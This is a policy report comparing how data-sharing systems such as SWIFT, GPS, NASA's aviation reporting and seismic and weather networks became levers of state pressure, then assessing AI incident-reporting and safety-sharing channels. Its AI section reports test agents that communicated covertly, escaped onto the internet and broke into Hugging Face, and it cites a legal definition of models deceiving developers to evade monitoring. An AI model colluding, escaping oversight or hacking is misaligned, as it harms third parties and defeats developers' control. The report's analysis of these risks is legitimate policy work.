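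Bond meant to keep the reports anonymous, but many pilots and controllers didn't trust the FAA and saw his plan as a threat to confidentiality too. John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, disputed the figures. At the time, the FAA had 45 days after an incident to ask NASA whether anyone had reported it. Burton found that about 28 percent of the blocked cases failed because the FAA missed this deadline, and he blamed the FAA's equipment or procedures for another 40 percent.

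A compromise took effect in July 1979. One report had previously protected everyone involved in an incident, but now each person had to file their own and prove they had done so, which meant the FAA no longer needed to ask NASA whether a report existed. The compromise also added the ban on using reports to federal regulations. Reynard thought that keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system.

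Eisenbraun worried that the narrower waiver would discourage some reports. The number of reports nevertheless grew from about 5,000 a year in the late 1970s to 106,087 in 2023. The growth does not prove the change was harmless, because filing has become easier and airlines can now send NASA copies of reports from their own programmes.

### Hazards found and fixed

In the 1970s a pilot was flying by sight towards Las Vegas on a moonless night. A controller gave him a heading and told him to descend to 3,500 feet at his own discretion. Worried about the mountains, he asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before he learned that it was 4,800 feet. He reported this to NASA, which had already received a similar report from Las Vegas. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedures there. The United crew had needed a channel like this for their warning in 1974.

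Many fixes are more mundane. In 2023, NASA alerted the FAA to confusion over a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting to proceed. The FAA found that one of its published charts and the controllers' chart gave different directions for the pattern, and arranged a correction.

According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has issued more than 8,150 alerts in total. Alerts have become much rarer relative to reports. According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, the system received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alerts in its first quarter, or one alert for every 11 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or one for every 246. Many reports probably repeat known problems, but analysts may also have less time for each one.

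### Accident records in court

Accident investigations follow different rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, requires each country to have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator. Under Annex 13 of the international aviation treaty, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and the investigation must be separate from any judicial proceedings.

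Annex 13 protects cockpit recordings, statements to investigators, private medical information, air traffic control recordings, investigators' opinions and draft reports. A country may release them for another purpose only if a designated authority, which can be a court, decides that the case for disclosure outweighs the likely harm to current and future investigations. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) calls this the balancing test. The concern is that witnesses will stop speaking openly if prosecutors can use what they say. A separate annex bars the use of voluntary safety reports in disciplinary, civil and criminal proceedings, with exceptions.

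Courts have released protected records several times. In New Zealand, they let police obtain the cockpit voice recording from an airliner that crashed near Palmerston North in 1995. Prosecutors charged the captain with manslaughter, and a jury acquitted him in 2001. Britain's *Civil Aviation (Investigation of Air Accidents and Incidents) Regulations 1996* expressly allowed courts to order disclosure. In 2015 a Scottish judge ordered investigators to give prosecutors the voice and flight data recorder from a helicopter that had crashed off Shetland, killing four people.

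After a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham air show and killed 11 people, Sussex Police asked for the investigators' material. In 2016, the High Court in London released cockpit film but withheld the pilot's statements, because releasing them would discourage others from speaking frankly to investigators. The distinction is sensible because a camera records whether or not the pilot trusts the investigators. A jury acquitted the pilot of manslaughter in 2019.

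Many countries protect these records less well. *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* (Desjardin, 2020) reports that countries worldwide scored 49 percent in ICAO's audits on having laws against disclosing cockpit recordings, and 42 percent on cooperation and separation between investigators and the judiciary. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that criminal inquiries in some countries override safety investigations and restrict investigators' access to evidence.

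The same firm finds that a disproportionate share of the investigations that never produce a full public report involve conflict zones, suspected hostile acts or intelligence matters. A government that may have caused a crash has a strong motive to control the evidence. In March 2026, ICAO (2026) announced changes to Annex 13 meant to stop conflicts of interest from halting or compromising investigations.

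### Why report counts do not measure danger

ASRS reports can show that a hazard exists, but not how common it is. Suppose one kind of mistake happens 1,000 times a year and pilots report 30 percent of cases, while another happens 10,000 times and they report 1 percent. NASA would receive 300 reports of the first and 100 of the second, so the rarer mistake would look three times as common. The waiver makes this problem worse by giving pilots an extra reason to report events that could bring a penalty.

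The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) concluded that voluntary reports cannot provide statistically valid measures of safety. Changes in the number of reports are also hard to interpret. Reports fell 39 percent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the drop is weak evidence about whether each flight had become safer.

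### Why rival states have left it alone

ASRS serves one country, where the same regulator oversees everyone who uses the waiver. Britain, Canada, China, Japan and others run their own confidential systems, so the United States could do little harm to a foreign airline by excluding its pilots from ASRS. A rival government would gain little by breaking into ASRS, because it can already search the public database, and most reports of misread charts or wrong altitudes are far less useful to an attacker than details of an unpatched software flaw.

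The main danger of capture or purpose expansion has therefore come from inside the United States, where the FAA had an interest in using the reports to enforce its rules. NASA's independence and the destruction of names have held up well against that pressure. But the FAA itself asked for these safeguards, and Congress could question the agency's head when he tried to weaken the waiver. The system has not had to withstand a determined foreign intelligence service or a government willing to break its own rules.

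The FAA could also weaken the system by cutting its funding. When NASA asked for public comments on the programme in 2025, some people feared cuts. Wiles, speaking for a pilots' association, said in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that the association had heard the request was only a routine review.

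## What the six cases share and where they differ

How long a system operated before it was first used for pressure ranges from zero, for China's flaw reports, to about 40 years, for weather data. No foreign state is known to have used American aviation safety reports for pressure.

| Case | Original purpose | Who runs the hub | Whose law reaches it | Pressure used | Trigger | Years to first pressure | Substitute | Safeguard |
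|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | Payment instructions between banks | A cooperative owned by banks | Belgium and the EU; the US through a Virginia data centre until 2010, and since then through threats of sanctions | Watching; excluding | Attacks of 2001; Iran's nuclear programme | 24 (watching), 35 (excluding) | CIPS and SPFS, both partial | SWIFT's refusals failed in 2001; the 2010 limits on searches have mostly held |
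| GPS | Military navigation | The US military | US | Degrading | No single event | 12 | Galileo, BeiDou and GLONASS | Removing the feature from new satellites has held; nothing prevents regional jamming |
| Seismic data | Earthquake science and detecting nuclear tests | A treaty body in Vienna; host countries run most stations | Each host government's, over its own stations | Withholding (probable) | Russian accident of 2019 | 24, from the 1995 trial | Neighbouring countries' stations | Overlap between stations held; voluntary transmission failed |
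| Weather data | Forecasting | National services; EUMETSAT for Europe's satellites | Each government's; European governments' over EUMETSAT | Threat to withhold; excluding | Commercial rivalry; invasion of Ukraine | About 40 (threat), 72 (excluding), from 1950 | Other countries' satellites, in part | The basic exchange held; Russian satellite licences did not |
| Flaw reports | Fixing flaws before attackers learn of them | Ministries, agencies and companies | China's, the EU's and the US's, each over its own channels | Using warnings to attack (suspected); delaying or excluding | No single event | 0, from China's 2021 rule | New databases for public flaws; none for a secret warning | Microsoft's confidentiality agreement failed in 2012, by its account; the EU's rules are too new to judge |
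| Aviation reports | Learning from mistakes | NASA | US | None by a foreign state | None | None in 50 years | Other countries' own systems | Destroying names has held |

The year counts are less exact than they look. If the seismic count began with the American-funded network of the 1960s, it would be more than 50 years. The GPS count runs from the first satellite launch, which the National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) dates to February 1978, to the start of Selective Availability in 1990. Selective Availability degraded the signal for everyone and came with no demand, so a strict reader might not count it as pressure. GPS would then have no well-documented instance of pressure, because the evidence that the United States jammed Chinese or Indian users is thin.

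### Growth and the timing of pressure

Farrell and Newman argue that a network's growth turns it into a weapon only if a state has jurisdiction over it and institutions able to use it. The dates in the table can't confirm that growth alone is enough, because almost any network that lasts 20 years has grown, whether or not anyone has used it for pressure. For example, pilots and other aviation workers now send NASA about 20 times as many reports a year as in the late 1970s, and the reports have stayed confidential.

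GPS became more open as it grew. *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995) observed that civilians were using it for everything from air traffic control to the internet. The same year, the National Academies recommended that the government set the deliberate error to zero immediately and deactivate the feature after three years, keeping the right to restore the error until then. Each new user added to the economic cost of the error, while corrections made it less useful against an enemy. GPS is therefore a counterexample to the claim that growth always leads to weaponization. Growth may still make pressure more likely on average, but six cases are too few to tell.

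SWIFT allows a better test because its position changed suddenly. In the September 2026 interview with Krugman, Farrell recalled that American investigators had tried to subpoena SWIFT's data before the attacks of 2001. SWIFT asked for help from its friends in the US Treasury, which saw protecting the financial system from the national security agencies as part of its job. After the attacks, the Treasury issued subpoenas itself. Growth cannot explain the change, since SWIFT was practically the same size before and after. It can explain why the data were worth demanding, since investigators would have learned much less from a network of a few hundred banks.

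Growth also doesn't always bring concentration. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a paper on Hungary's electric-vehicle battery industry, argues that a country is exposed when something vital reaches it through a single foreign-controlled channel, and that nobody holds a chokepoint when several channels exist. SWIFT grew and remained the main channel. Use of satellite navigation also grew, but the number of systems rose from one to four. However, counting channels can exaggerate the protection they give. A jammer can drown out the main civil signals of GPS, Galileo and BeiDou together because they share a frequency, and many payments through China's CIPS have relied on SWIFT messages.

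Satellite navigation costs billions, yet it has attracted more complete substitutes than bank messaging has, which also qualifies Drezner's suggestion that technologies with massive fixed costs are harder to displace. A government can pay for satellites by itself, and its receivers will work even if no other country uses the system, but it can't buy a messaging network's members in the same way. Drezner's point that state-built networks arouse suspicion fits better, since everyone knew that GPS belonged to the American military.

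### Jurisdiction, security shocks and new purposes

Every hub in the table falls under some state's jurisdiction, so jurisdiction does little to explain why governments used some hubs for pressure and not others. It better explains which governments can apply the pressure. The United States could demand SWIFT's European messages while a copy was in Virginia, but needed Europe's consent once the copy was gone. One can be fairly confident of this pattern, although it is partly true by definition.

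Working out who has jurisdiction over a hub is harder. In the same interview, Newman told Krugman that the United States often looks for a legal route through the people who run a company, such as Americans on SWIFT's board. A map of data centres would not show that route or the sanctions threat that SWIFT gave in to in 2018.

A security shock can remove a government's reluctance to use a hub, but whether the government then restricts or opens access depends on who would be hurt. The United States switched Selective Availability off in August 1990, the month Iraq invaded Kuwait, and left it off until July 1991, according to *Selective availability a bad memory for GPS developers and users*, an article by Spirent, which makes navigation test equipment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* explains that many American soldiers were using commercial receivers, some of them sent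 by their families. The war therefore led the United States to make the civil signal more accurate, because degrading it would have misled its own soldiers.

The same contrast appeared after the attacks of September 2001. The Treasury turned to SWIFT's records, but GPS was left alone. *Selective Availability* reproduces a notice dated 17 September confirming that the deliberate GPS error would stay off. Secretly reading bank messages did American banks little immediate harm, whereas degrading GPS would have hurt American pilots and drivers the same day.

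The shock also left some restraints in place. Farrell and Newman note that the United States wrote exceptions into its sanctions so that technology companies could support open communication in countries such as Iran, even as its intelligence agencies expanded their surveillance of the internet. The comparison supports moderate confidence that shocks matter most where the host can act easily. Shocks aren't necessary, though, since China's flaw-reporting rule followed years of policy and no single crisis explains it.

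Data-sharing arrangements commonly expand beyond their original purpose, often without harm. The seismic system's members agreed to its use for tsunami warnings, whereas SWIFT's banks had no say in counterterrorism searches. Pilots had some protection because they could stop reporting if the FAA used their reports to punish them. These cases suggest that a new use does less damage when those who supply the data can refuse to allow it. Confidence in this pattern should be low to moderate, because suppliers may agree more readily to uses that threaten nobody.

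### Hosts, contributors and recipients

The position from which a party applies pressure explains more of the differences than a system's size does. In SWIFT and GPS the power belongs to the host, meaning whoever controls or can compel the hub. In seismic and weather data it belongs mainly to contributors, who can stop supplying readings. In flaw reports, the recipient of a warning can use it to attack. (Some systems have more than one of these positions. EUMETSAT, for example, is a host when it distributes satellite data.)

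Growth affects each position differently, as some simple arithmetic shows.

**Hosts.** If a network is worth more to each member the more other members it can reach, then as the network grows, exclusion harms the excluded member more and each of the others less. In a network of 11, an excluded member loses all ten of its connections, and each of the others loses one of its ten. In a network of 1,001, the excluded member loses 1,000 connections, and each of the others loses one of its 1,000. This doesn't apply to GPS, because a receiver works equally well however many others exist.

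**Contributors.** Withholding data gives a contributor less leverage as the network grows, provided that the new stations cover the same ground. If equally good stations measure the same thing with independent errors, the error of their average is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of stations. Losing one station out of ten then raises the error by about 5 percent, and losing one out of 100 raises it by about 0.5 percent. More stations in France, however, would do little to replace Russian weather balloons in Siberia.

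**Recipients.** If each recipient of a secret warning independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where *n* is now the number of recipients. That chance is just under 10 percent with ten recipients and 63 percent with 100. Growth is dangerous here even if nobody controls the hub, because one dishonest or careless member can leak the warning.

The arithmetic is certain, but it rests on crude assumptions, since real members differ greatly in size and honesty. Each effect runs in the same direction as in the cases, although there are only one or two cases for each position.

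These differences explain why a remedy that works in one system can do harm in another. The seismic data centre gives every signatory the same raw readings, so the host has little exclusive information to exploit. If a software company did the same with unpatched flaws, it would help every attacker who could obtain membership. A company can instead limit the recipients, as Microsoft did when it restricted early notice to members in some countries, but that gives the company the power to exclude.

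Compulsory reporting has a similar drawback. It would help when a government switches off its radionuclide stations after an accident, because withholding the data would then be a breach. But requiring reports of software flaws gives the recipient more flaws it could use in attacks.

The cases also conflict over anonymity. NASA protects pilots by destroying any record of who sent each report, since a pilot's identity would be useful mainly to someone who wanted to punish her. In the seismic system, each reading must be traceable to the exact station that sent it, both to prevent forgery and because the station's identity is part of the evidence.

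Even a precaution against technical failure can shift power, as SWIFT's second data centre did. We can be confident that such conflicts exist because they follow from how the systems work. How serious they are depends on the value of the data and how much members trust one another.

### How the choice of cases affects the answer

The six systems are not a random sample. SWIFT is famous largely because governments used it for pressure, and the aviation system is well known partly because its confidentiality lasted. A mixed set like this is useful for finding differences, but the proportion of these cases that involved pressure can't be used to estimate how common pressure is in data-sharing arrangements generally.

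Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly a selective sample can mislead. Many scholars had studied fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore, noticed that their governments restricted trade unions, and concluded that repressing labour helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression and compared the scores with their growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries, the scores accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. In a much broader sample of developing countries, they accounted for 7 percent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. She acknowledged that this simple test did not disprove the hypothesis, since other factors might be hiding a real effect.

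The same mistake is easy to make with networks. Suppose 160 of 200 technical arrangements have grown a great deal, and governments have used ten of those 160 for pressure. Someone who studies only those ten will find that every one grew, but governments have never used the other 150, or 94 percent of the growing networks, for pressure.

Adding cases without pressure helps only if pressure was possible in them. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) recommends this test for choosing negative cases. The aviation system provides very little evidence about foreign coercion, because a foreign government had almost nothing to gain from using it to apply pressure. It is a fair test of whether a regulator can resist using reports for punishment, since the FAA had motive and opportunity. A better negative case for pressure between states is the basic exchange of weather observations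 after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Governments had stopped sharing such readings in wartime before and could have done so again, but the exchange seems to have continued.

Farrell and Newman recognized part of the problem. They chose finance and the internet because both mattered to security and were reputed to be decentralized, which made them a harder test for a theory about hubs. But the US government used both for surveillance, so neither is a negative case.

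A second bias works in the opposite direction, making threats look less effective than they are. Game Theory 101's *Selection Problems* explains that if a threat of sanctions is frightening enough, the target gives in before anyone carries it out. The public record of sanctions therefore contains mostly the weaker threats, which the target thought it could survive. Drezner adds that many attempts to weaponize networks failed because the targets saw them coming and took precautions, so famous cases can exaggerate how often networks become weapons.

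### What a fair sample would need

A researcher would first have to define the population, for example all arrangements in which organizations from at least three countries routinely exchange technical data. The researcher would have to list obscure and defunct systems as well as successful ones, and draw cases from that list before finding out whether anyone had used them for pressure. For each year a system operated, the researcher would record its size, its concentration, the states with jurisdiction over it, any security shock, and any threat or act of pressure. Yearly records matter because a system that has run peacefully for five years has had less time to be used for pressure than one that has run for 50.

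Even a fairly small random sample would improve on the existing evidence. If 12 of 60 randomly sampled arrangements involved pressure, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 12 to 32 percent. That range is wide, but it would rule out both that weaponization is almost universal and that it hardly ever happens.

Secrecy makes surveillance hard to count. A researcher who classified SWIFT in 2005 would have found no pressure, because newspapers did not reveal the Treasury's searches of its data until 2006. Some systems that look untouched today may also be under secret surveillance, so any count is a minimum.

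The closest thing to a fair sample is *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), which reports 488 exits from international organizations since 1914, across 198 countries and 534 organizations. About 80 percent were withdrawals and the rest were suspensions. There have been three or four withdrawals a year, and they have not become more frequent. About half the countries that withdrew later came back. Countries are no more likely to leave organizations with more authority, which is evidence against the idea that strong institutions drive their members away.

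This is useful evidence about leaving, but the study covers only treaty-based organizations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, which excludes SWIFT, GPS and NASA's reporting system. It also relies mainly on news reports, which are likely to miss quiet disputes.

A count of exits also misses successful threats. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. It used the threat to negotiate lower costs for itself, then cancelled its departure before the waiting period ended. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that countries do not carry out about 90 percent of their threats to withdraw, but that figure alone does not show how many of those threats were bluffs and how many got results.

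*Are authoritative international organizations challenged more?* (Dijkstra and Ghassim) tracks member states' criticisms as well as their withdrawals, so it includes conflicts that never lead to withdrawal. A similar dataset for technical networks would need to record instances of watching, excluding, degrading, withholding and falsifying. Until someone builds one, any estimate of how often these networks become instruments of pressure is a guess.

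## AI safety and risk information as it is shared today

Channels for sharing AI safety and risk information are too new to add much to the record of data sharing being used as pressure. California's incident-reporting law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. But we can still ask whether each channel has a hub, and whether a government has the jurisdiction and capable institutions that Farrell and Newman say it needs to use that hub.

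| Channel | What is shared | Who holds it | Whose law reaches the holder | Who is left out | Is there a hub? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports; summaries of risks from models used inside companies | The state's emergency services office | California's | The public, other companies, foreign governments | Yes, but too little passes through it to give leverage |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports, from January 2027 | The state's financial regulator | New York's | The public | A small one, which would grow if states pooled their reports |
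| EU AI Act | Reports of serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | The EU's | The public, governments outside the EU | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | The Forum and its member companies | Mainly US law | Chinese companies, smaller developers, most governments | It could become one |
| International network of institutes | Test methods and joint test results | Each institute | Each member's own | China and most other countries | No central one, but the US and UK institutes have the best access |
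| Public databases | Incidents reported in the news | The OECD and a nonprofit | Matters little, since anyone can copy the data | Nobody | Too thin to give leverage |
| White House accord | Outside audits of six companies | The companies and their auditors | US law | Not settled | It could acquire one |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Disclosures of risks and incidents | Nobody yet | Not settled | Not settled | No |

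### Incident reports in California, New York and the EU

SB 53 applies to companies that train general-purpose models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a collection of AI laws, defines four kinds of incident:

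- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law defines such risks as ones that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
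- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

A thief could therefore copy a company's most advanced model without the company having to report it, as long as nobody was hurt.

The law's first big test came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well a group of AI agents could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block attacks. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, describes how the agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet together and broke into Hugging Face. Most were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model. California said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety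 law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

The 15-day reporting deadline also makes the law a poor source of early warnings. In 2026, attackers needed about 20 hours to turn a software flaw into a working attack. The reports can help officials understand what went wrong, but other companies would usually need the information much sooner.

Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries may be more revealing than the incident reports because they concern systems that outsiders cannot test. The office must limit access to staff who need to see them. It collects both kinds of report through a confidential portal listed on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

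The office or the state's attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The permitted recipients do not include foreign governments or other AI companies. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that the copies sent to legislators may have trade secrets removed. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary that names no companies.

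A less noticed clause lets California accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Companies may then choose to follow the federal rule, which does not have to require that anything be sent to California. If most companies did so, the federal government would hold the reports and California would have to ask for them.

New York's RAISE Act uses similar definitions but sets a 72-hour deadline. It also exempts the reports from public records requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and notes that a law in Illinois also starts in 2027. New York's financial regulator will collect the reports through a new office,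 and the attorney general has created a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The regulator's new office made its first full-time hire only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential reports with other states over a platform that financial regulators already use. This would keep small offices from duplicating one another's work, but it would also create a hub where none exists. Anyone who could compel the platform's operator could read reports that would otherwise be held in separate state offices.

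Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The code of practice that accompanies the act gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A theft of model weights can count as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, so the AI Office could learn of thefts that California would not.

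All three governments meet the theory's conditions, since they receive the reports themselves and have agencies to enforce the rules. What they lack is anyone who depends on the channel. A bank needs SWIFT to make payments, but an AI company gets nothing from these offices that it would miss if they cut it off. Governments can use the reports only to watch companies or for purposes that the law did not intend. (The EU can also restrict a model's sale in Europe, but that power comes from the size of its market.)

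This could change in California. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that the law's main value is the evidence it generates, and that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that include wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing and a state power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model.

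Wider reporting would give California a much better view of the companies. The shutdown power would give it a chokepoint, because many of the people and businesses that use these companies' models are abroad. The recommendations describe this as an emergency power, but the precedents from banking and satellite navigation suggest that foreign governments would notice it anyway.

### Exchange among companies and among institutes

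Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an American nonprofit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them and capabilities that cause concern.

The Forum is the AI channel that most resembles SWIFT in its early years. Competing companies effectively own it, joined it for a practical purpose, and trust one another more than they trust outsiders. The Forum and all six companies are subject to US law, so the US government could subpoena what they exchange. How much it would get depends on whether the Forum keeps copies, as SWIFT did, or only helps members contact one another.

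Exclusion from the Forum would be a weaker threat, because *S* in the min(*L*, *S*) formula is very small for a company that can telephone five others. A smaller developer or a Chinese company cannot do that, but it is already outside the Forum and has no membership to lose.

Governments have their own network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which launched in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American bodies had already dropped "safety" from their names and are now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar shift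 in international AI meetings, from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

Members develop test methods and run joint tests but keep their own data, so there is no central operator for a government to compel. Their access to models is unequal, however. Most of the leading AI companies outside China are American, some have large operations in Britain, and they let the American and British institutes test models before release. The other members depend on what those two institutes choose to share, so the main concern is that either could withhold information to exert pressure.

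Public databases of AI incidents pose almost no risk of becoming instruments of pressure. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs one, and a nonprofit runs another, the AI Incident Database. Both rely on news reports, so anyone can copy or rebuild them, but they miss whatever companies keep private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a public review of the science, contains conclusions rather than raw incident data. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in an earlier edition.

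### A voluntary accord and a proposed compact

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments, and "super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

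The auditors could become a hub for sensitive information without anyone intending it. If few firms have the skills and the six companies all hire the same one or two, rather than six different ones, those firms will know more about unreleased American models than most governments do. California is also setting up a register of AI auditors and a framework for independent organizations that verify AI safety, and the same firms may apply for both kinds of work. A government could then learn about several companies by compelling one auditor to disclose what it knows. The risk also depends on who may read the audits, which a voluntary accord can leave to the companies or to later negotiation.

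In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a broader agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Unlike the network of institutes, the G20 includes China and Russia, so the compact could connect rivals that now share very little information. It has no text, secretariat or database yet, so it gives nobody leverage.

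### What Britain and the United States should share with other institutes

Lara Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, has made the most specific proposal for what the network of institutes should share. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), she starts with information that would build trust, agreement or other institutes' skills if shared. For each kind, she asks whether it is sensitive or belongs to a company, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share it by default. If the answer to either is clearly yes, they should keep it out of the network for now, though Britain and the United States might still give it to a trusted ally. They should decide everything else case by case.

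| Tier | Examples | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | Lessons on running an institute; standards for testing and managing risk; testing software; definitions of an AI incident | They help other institutes and reveal little about any company |
| "Gray Area": decide case by case | Early research; forecasts of capabilities; detailed test methods; test results for models already released | A method that draws out a dangerous ability in a test could also help someone misuse it |
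| "High Trust": keep out of the network for now | Reports of cyberattacks on AI companies; test results and access before a model's release; model weights and trade secrets | A leak could help thieves, competitors or rival states |

Results from pre-release tests move from "High Trust" to the "Gray Area" on the day the model comes out. Other governments would therefore learn what a model can do only once their own citizens might be using it, which makes the warning less useful.

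Thurnherr's caution about leaks is reasonable, since the risk grows with every recipient, as it does with information about software flaws. An institute that leaks a company's secrets may also lose its access, since the companies cooperate largely by choice. She acknowledges that this concern would fade if institutes gained the power to demand information.

The proposal is much less useful against pressure from one member on another. Its default tier contains only information that a government cannot take back once others have a copy. Britain and the United States would keep the information worth withholding, which loses value with time and has no other source, such as warnings about a model that is about to be released. Members could also end up agreeing on what counts as an incident without telling one another about the most serious ones, although Thurnherr allows that less detailed incident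 reports might be safe to share.

### Where rivals could work together

Thurnherr wrote for a network made up largely of friendly governments. She is also one of the 22 authors of a study that asks what rivals such as the United States and China could do together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks:

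- Joint safety research could make the most powerful AI systems more capable everywhere, since some techniques improve safety and performance together.
- It could help a rival catch up.
- It could expose other secrets. To study how AI might attack a country's networks, for instance, researchers may need to know how those networks work.
- It could give a rival a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a back door in shared software.

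They then use these risks to assess four areas of work. They judge researching verification and writing shared protocols to be less challenging than building shared infrastructure and developing evaluations. They do not rank the areas within each pair, and add that rivals need not avoid the harder two.

**Verification** means checking a claim someone has made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. It tends to reveal less than an open-ended investigation. The study compares it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still learn how its security works, and a partner could build a hidden weakness into the checking method so it can cheat later. Simmons's subliminal channels show that this worry is realistic. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing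 the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws in them.

**Protocols** record common knowledge, so they need not reveal secrets or involve access to anyone's models. They include shared definitions of an AI incident and rules on who should be told about which kinds. The main danger is political, because countries and companies have long tried to bend international standards in their own favour. The study gives the example of Chinese actors who promoted telecommunications standards that suited them and then enforced those standards on foreign companies in China, but it treats such abuse as an exception.

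**Infrastructure** is riskier to share because people can use it for many purposes. Someone could use a shared computing centre built for safety research to train a dangerous model. Software for running tests carries less of this risk. The network of institutes has already used two such tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, in a joint exercise.

**Evaluations** can reveal how to get more out of a model. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers of some reasoning models then built the instruction in. A reliable test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to produce that ability a way to measure progress. Rivals could more safely work together on tests for false or biased answers, or on the basic science of testing.

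This ranking is a careful judgement, and the study does not estimate how likely each harm is or how much good each kind of cooperation would do. An area can also be low in risk partly because little of value is shared in it. The study's agreement with Thurnherr's proposal about standards is weaker support than it looks, because she worked on both.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents unauthorized nuclear explosions. The design was simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons, and both countries were safer if both had the device.

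American and Chinese researchers also exchange a good deal of information without official channels. Since 2017, Americans publishing on AI safety have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country. Government cooperation was much more limited when the study appeared, consisting mainly of a meeting in Geneva in May 2024 and an agreement that November to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Open publication gives China a partial alternative to the network of institutes that excludes it, but doesn't provide early test results on American models.

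### The leverage states already have over AI

Governments can put considerable pressure on AI companies and foreign developers without touching any safety channel. Three measures from 2026 show how.

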